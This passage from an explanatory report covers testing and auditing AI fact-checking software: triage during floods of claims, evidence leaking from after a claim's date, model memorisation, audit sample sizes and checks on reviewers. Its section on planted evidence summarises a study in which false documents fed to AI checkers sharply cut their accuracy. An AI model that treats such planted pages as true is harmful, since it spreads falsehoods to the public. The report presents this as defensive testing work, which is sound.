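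| Machine with audit | 2.4 | 0 | 21.6 | 0 |
| Most harmful first | 1.7 | 6 | 6.5 | 126 |

During the flood, the reviewers make 48 × 0.03 = 1.4 mistakes under every plan. With the audit, the machine makes another 252 × 0.08 = 20.2 mistakes that nobody catches, and the public would have seen 24 wrong verdicts before the audit corrected any. Under the third plan, the machine answers 126 claims and gets 126 × 0.04 = 5.0 wrong.

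On an ordinary day, the plans differ by about one wrong verdict, so an organisation could use the wrong plan for months without noticing. The next table shows how the number of wrong verdicts on the flood day changes with each assumption.

| Changed assumption | Order of arrival | Machine with audit | Most harmful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| A check takes an hour | 0.7 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
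| Reviewers are wrong on 16% | 7.7 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
| The machine is wrong on 8%, however confident it is | 1.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 |
| The machine is wrong on 30%, however confident it is | 1.4 | 77.0 | 39.2 |

The machine's error rate on fresh claims matters most. A rate of 30% is plausible, since the chatbots NewsGuard tested in June 2025 gave false answers 28% of the time, although the test covered only false claims. An organisation that measured an error rate of 8% on old claims and relied on that figure during a flood could publish several times as many wrong verdicts as it expected.

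Longer checks hardly change the number of wrong verdicts, but they leave more claims unanswered. If a check takes an hour, reviewers who take claims in order of arrival leave 276 unanswered instead of 252. The Faktisk adviser gave half an hour as the shortest time, so checks may well take an hour.

Counting every mistake equally also hides the main advantage of the third plan. Suppose 20 of the 300 claims could lead to deaths, such as a false report that a flooded road is safe. Reviewers who check claims in order of arrival would reach only about three of them. With the audit, about 1.4 of the 20 verdicts would still be wrong at the day's end if the machine's error rate is 8%, and about five if it is 30%. If reviewers check all 20 first, 0.6 would be wrong at either rate.

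That result depends on recognising the 20 dangerous claims. If the ranking misses six of them, the machine will answer about three and label the other three. With a machine error rate of 30%, the expected number of wrong verdicts on dangerous claims rises from 0.6 to 1.3. Claims also arrive throughout the day, so reviewers can't know in the morning which 48 will be the most harmful. They need to keep some time free for the afternoon.

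The organisation can also change what the machine does during the flood. If 4% of the machine's confident answers are wrong, the third plan gives the public about 121 correct extra verdicts and five wrong ones. If 30% are wrong, the public gets about 88 correct and 38 wrong. Until the organisation knows which rate is closer to the truth, it can label all 252 remaining claims "not yet verified" while its reviewers work on the 48 most harmful.

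## Testing the system before and after launch

An operator that wants to learn how often its software is wrong about fresh claims has to test it on claims whose outcome nobody knows yet. Most benchmarks use old claims, so the model's training data may include the outcome, and the evidence supplied with a claim may include pages published later. The software won't have either advantage during a real event.

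### How much later evidence helps

Lu and Setiawan measured both advantages with the model Qwen3-14B. They used the AVeriTeC claims that fact-checkers had either supported or refuted.

The test set doesn't record when each page of evidence first appeared, so the researchers looked for dates in web addresses and page metadata. They found a trustworthy date for only 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 19% of those were dated after the claim. For many other pages, they knew only when a web archive had saved a copy. They counted these pages as earlier evidence only if the copy was saved before the claim, because a later copy doesn't show whether the page already existed when the claim was made.

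The model then judged each claim twice, once with up to five pieces of evidence known to be from the same day as the claim or earlier, and once with up to five pieces of any date.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, evidence of any date | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
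| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

For 54% of the claims, the model had no evidence to read in the first condition, so the gain of 9.0 points mostly measures the benefit of having any evidence. The 3.1 points in the second row are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight in the strict sense, because the first condition also excluded older pages that the researchers couldn't date. For the same reason, the 54% figure is not an estimate of how often no evidence existed.

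On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, which contains claims about numbers, allowing evidence of any date raised accuracy by only 0.05 points. This doesn't mean that the model was unaffected by hindsight, because about 91% of the evidence it received would have passed the date check anyway, compared with 32% on AVeriTeC, and 70% of claims came with exactly the same evidence in both conditions. An operator who runs this comparison should first measure how much of the evidence differs between conditions.

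A small gain can also mean that a system makes little use of its evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations of each claim and its evidence, and it scored about the same with either kind of evidence. The classifier seems to have relied mainly on information already stored in the model.

### What the model remembers

Lu and Setiawan tested memory directly by giving Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims without evidence, then replacing names, places and dates with placeholders and testing it again. Recall of true claims fell from 0.42 to 0.13. The model rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true with the names in place, but as certainly false without them.

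Overall accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 because the model also rejected more of the false claims, which made up 68% of the set. A program that always answered "refuted" would also have scored 0.68. An operator who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the names hardly mattered.

Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. Its recall of true claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when names were hidden, and they conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from no longer being able to use memorized information. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "refuted", so its performance had little room to fall.

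Using claims from after the training cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to fact-check each claim from memory, then compared the facts in each response with those in the published article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially answerable from old knowledge. The model with the highest figure has an unknown cutoff and may have been trained on some of the news.

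One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model that knows his birth year and the minimum age for senators can work out that he would be too young. This method is legitimate, but it won't help check claims about Millford's bridge.

When the models could search the web, their accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower on the less familiar claims, although for two models the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1 on the familiar claims, while GPT-5.2 narrowly led on the rest. The method for spotting familiar claims is approximate, since its two main similarity measures agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample.

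Published fact-checks also poorly represent the claims a system will receive. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that adds 1,000 claims every quarter from professional fact-checkers. Only about 0.3% of the published checks found the claim sound, so a program that rejected everything would score very well on an unadjusted sample. The researchers balanced the set by having models write corrected versions of false claims. An operator can avoid the problem by drawing test claims from its own queue, which will contain true ones.

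### Why a date filter is not enough

An operator testing the system on past claims cannot rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date-filtered searches with about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% and 55% of the questions, respectively.

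They found four ways for later information to get through:

- A publisher updates an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article carries links to new ones. A list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page gives the wrong date. One that was supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
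- A page leaves something out. A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war, so a model could infer that none had started by 2024.

These leaks can greatly improve a score. On 93 questions where a page had revealed the answer, a model's average squared error was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages containing strong leaks. Always predicting a 50% chance would give 0.25, so the clean pages barely helped. The researchers chose these questions for their severe leaks, so the average effect would be smaller.

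The order of search results can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. It prominently returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. Filtering out later pages would not correct that ranking. The safest approach is to save the evidence while the event is happening.

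### A point-in-time test

An operator can run such a test alongside its normal work:

1. **Collect new claims every day.** Draw them at random from the real queue, with some places reserved for local claims and for each language. Record the time to the minute.
2. **Freeze the evidence.** Save the search results in order, along with the full text and images of each page. A link is not enough, because the page may change.
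3. **Run the software without publishing.** Record its verdict, its confidence and the pages it used. If there are several versions, run them at the same time, as Suzgun and colleagues did with their six chatbots, so that they all search the same state of the web.
4. **Have two reviewers judge what was knowable then.** Don't show them the software's verdict or any later news. "Not enough evidence" must be one of the possible answers.
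5. **Repeat after one day, three days and a week.** Freeze the new evidence, run the software again and ask the reviewers for a new verdict.

If the software answers "refuted" at 8:40 to the claim that Millford's bridge has collapsed, the operator should count the verdict as unsupported, even though it will turn out to be right, because the evidence available at the time didn't justify it. Xu and colleagues use the same principle in LiveFact, but sort evidence by day instead of by minute.

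Reviewers need a rule for deciding what was knowable at the time. One prompt in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) has a model find the earliest date on which someone could reliably have verified each fact in public. The date of a document isn't enough to establish this, because a later document can contain an old fact. The human raters for *NewsBench* similarly receive the date of each AI answer and judge the answer by the evidence available then.

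A system that includes people should also be judged against what those people could have found out. At 8:40 the web has nothing useful about the bridge, but a resident who can see it could settle the question by phone. The operator should record separately what the public evidence supported and what a reviewer could have established with a call. Otherwise, it can't tell whether abstaining was the best anyone could do or whether a reviewer should have called. The operator can also use the saved pages to separate retrieval errors from errors of judgement.

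Frozen claims become much less useful for testing once a newer model has trained on text about their outcomes. Rothermel and colleagues found that models' errors without search rose markedly on claims from after each model's training cutoff, and they generally consider only the latest quarter of their benchmark reliable for testing. An operator that changes models therefore needs new claims, though it can still use the old ones to look for software faults.

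The results should show place, language and age of claim separately. This invented example covers 20 claims a day for 30 days:

| Claims | Number tested | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, over a day old | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| National, under a day old | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Local, over a day old | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Local, under a day old | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 600 | 36 | 6% |

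The overall error rate of 6% does not describe any of these groups well. The most worrying group is the smallest. It had six errors in 20 claims, so the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 12% to 54%. If each check takes half an hour, one reviewer would need 300 hours for the first round alone, so few organisations would have the staff time to make every group large.

### How many verdicts to audit

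Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for small medical trials that also works for verdicts. If a random sample of n verdicts contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At an error rate above this limit, a sample of that size would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

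| Random verdicts audited, none wrong | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Finding no errors in 300 verdicts puts the error rate below about 1%, but finding none in 20 verdicts from Millford is only weak evidence of accuracy there. If the software were wrong on 10% of Millford's claims, a sample of 20 would still have a 12% chance of containing no errors. A large national sample can't replace local testing. If 20 of the 300 verdicts were local, a 10% error rate among local claims would add only 0.7 points to the overall rate.

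Even one error in 20 verdicts raises the upper limit on the error rate considerably, to about 22%. Three errors in 300 raise it to about 2.6%.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. Forty verdicts on copies of the same rumour may all be right or wrong together, so checking all forty gives the operator little more information than checking one. The formula also assumes that the auditors are right. If auditors wrongly reject 3% of correct verdicts, they should report about nine errors in 300 verdicts even when the software has made none. An audit that finds no errors might therefore mean that the auditors are approving verdicts without checking them.

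### Why flagged cases give the wrong picture

Auditing only the verdicts that the software or the public has flagged is cheaper, and it will usually find more errors per hour. But it can't measure the error rate, and it can even show an improvement when the system is getting worse. In this invented example, a software update makes the model more confident:

| | Before the update | After the update |
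|---|---|---|
| Flagged verdicts | 100, of which 30 are wrong | 50, of which 10 are wrong |
| Other verdicts | 900, of which 45 are wrong | 950, of which 95 are wrong |
| Error rate among flagged verdicts | 30% | 20% |
| Error rate among all verdicts | 7.5% | 10.5% |

An auditor who saw only the flagged verdicts would report that errors had fallen by a third. The additional mistakes are among the verdicts that the software rated as high-confidence, which nobody checked.

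Drug regulators face a similar problem because doctors and patients report only some side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance that advises against using the rate of these voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

An operator can still examine flagged verdicts to find faults, but it also needs a random sample of all verdicts. If it samples extra local verdicts to get a usable error rate for them, it has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all verdicts when calculating the overall rate. Suppose local claims make up 5% of verdicts, and auditors who check equal numbers from each group find errors in 12% of the local ones and 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%, whereas the unweighted average would be 7%.

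### Testing against planted evidence

People can publish false pages hoping that an AI system will find them and treat them as true. A test that uses only ordinary evidence doesn't show how a checking system will respond to such pages. In *GPE* (July 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave checking systems three documents for each of 638 claims, then replaced one, two or all three with false ones. The claims and correct verdicts stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the documents.

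The table shows how often four methods, all using GPT-5.4, chose exactly the right label out of six. The false documents looked like ordinary reporting but had key facts wrong, and this kind did the most damage on average.

| Method | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Arguments for both sides, then a judgement | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
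| Separate check of each fact | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Assessment of evidence in several stages | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

With ordinary evidence, the methods were within five points of each other. Adding a single false document left the method that had been second best far behind the others. Some of its new errors were small, such as "mostly false" instead of "false", but when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, its score still fell from 82.5 to 61.4. No method was the most robust against every kind of false document, so an operator needs to test with several kinds.

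The study doesn't show how often planted pages reach a checker, because the researchers put them directly into the evidence. One false document in three is a large share for a national story that dozens of outlets have covered. But a search on a claim about Millford may find only one relevant page, and if that page is false, the software has nothing to compare it with.

An operator can run this test on the frozen claims by replacing some of the saved pages with false ones in a closed copy. The operator should never put the false pages on the open web, where other people and systems could find them. Besides accuracy, the operator should measure how often the software hands a claim to a reviewer when its sources conflict, and whether the reviewer then notices the false page.

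### What to watch after launch

The operator should count reversals, which are verdicts that change from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round, and record the reason for each. If new evidence prompted the change, the first verdict may have been reasonable, but many such reversals suggest that the system is publishing too early. If the evidence was already available, the first verdict was a mistake. A low count is reassuring only if someone also rechecks a random sample of old verdicts, because the count misses errors that nobody has revisited.

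**Reviewer agreement.** CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, warns that people may accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle, so it is a warning sign if reviewers agree with the system nearly 100% or nearly 0% of the time. Suppose an audit finds that 8% of the software's drafts are wrong. If reviewers approve 99 drafts out of 100, they are letting through at least seven of the eight expected errors.

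Agreement can also rise because the software has improved. To find out which explanation is right, the operator can put drafts with known errors into the queue, block them from publication and count how many the reviewers catch. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK data protection regulator's guidance on automated decisions about people, says human involvement must be active and not a "rubber stamp". EDPS (2026), from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design, and that riskier uses need more formal checks. Both documents concern personal data, but their advice suits fact-checking too. For example, an operator could use more test drafts for claims about physical danger.

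Reviewers may approve drafts faster when the queue grows, so it helps to plot queue length next to the agreement rate. It also helps to track the age of the oldest urgent claim and the average wait for local claims, because a short average wait can hide a few claims that nobody has touched. A sudden fall in the queue also needs an explanation, because the software's confidence may have risen so that it no longer sends difficult claims to reviewers.

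The operator should divide the number of complaints about each place by the number of verdicts about it, because raw counts mostly show where the users are. Even then, a lack of complaints is hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey that finds no burglaries in a city, which is much stronger evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. No complaints from Millford could mean that the verdicts were right, that hardly anyone read them or that residents didn't know how to object. To find out, the operator can pick a few random verdicts about places with no complaints and ask someone who lives there to check them.
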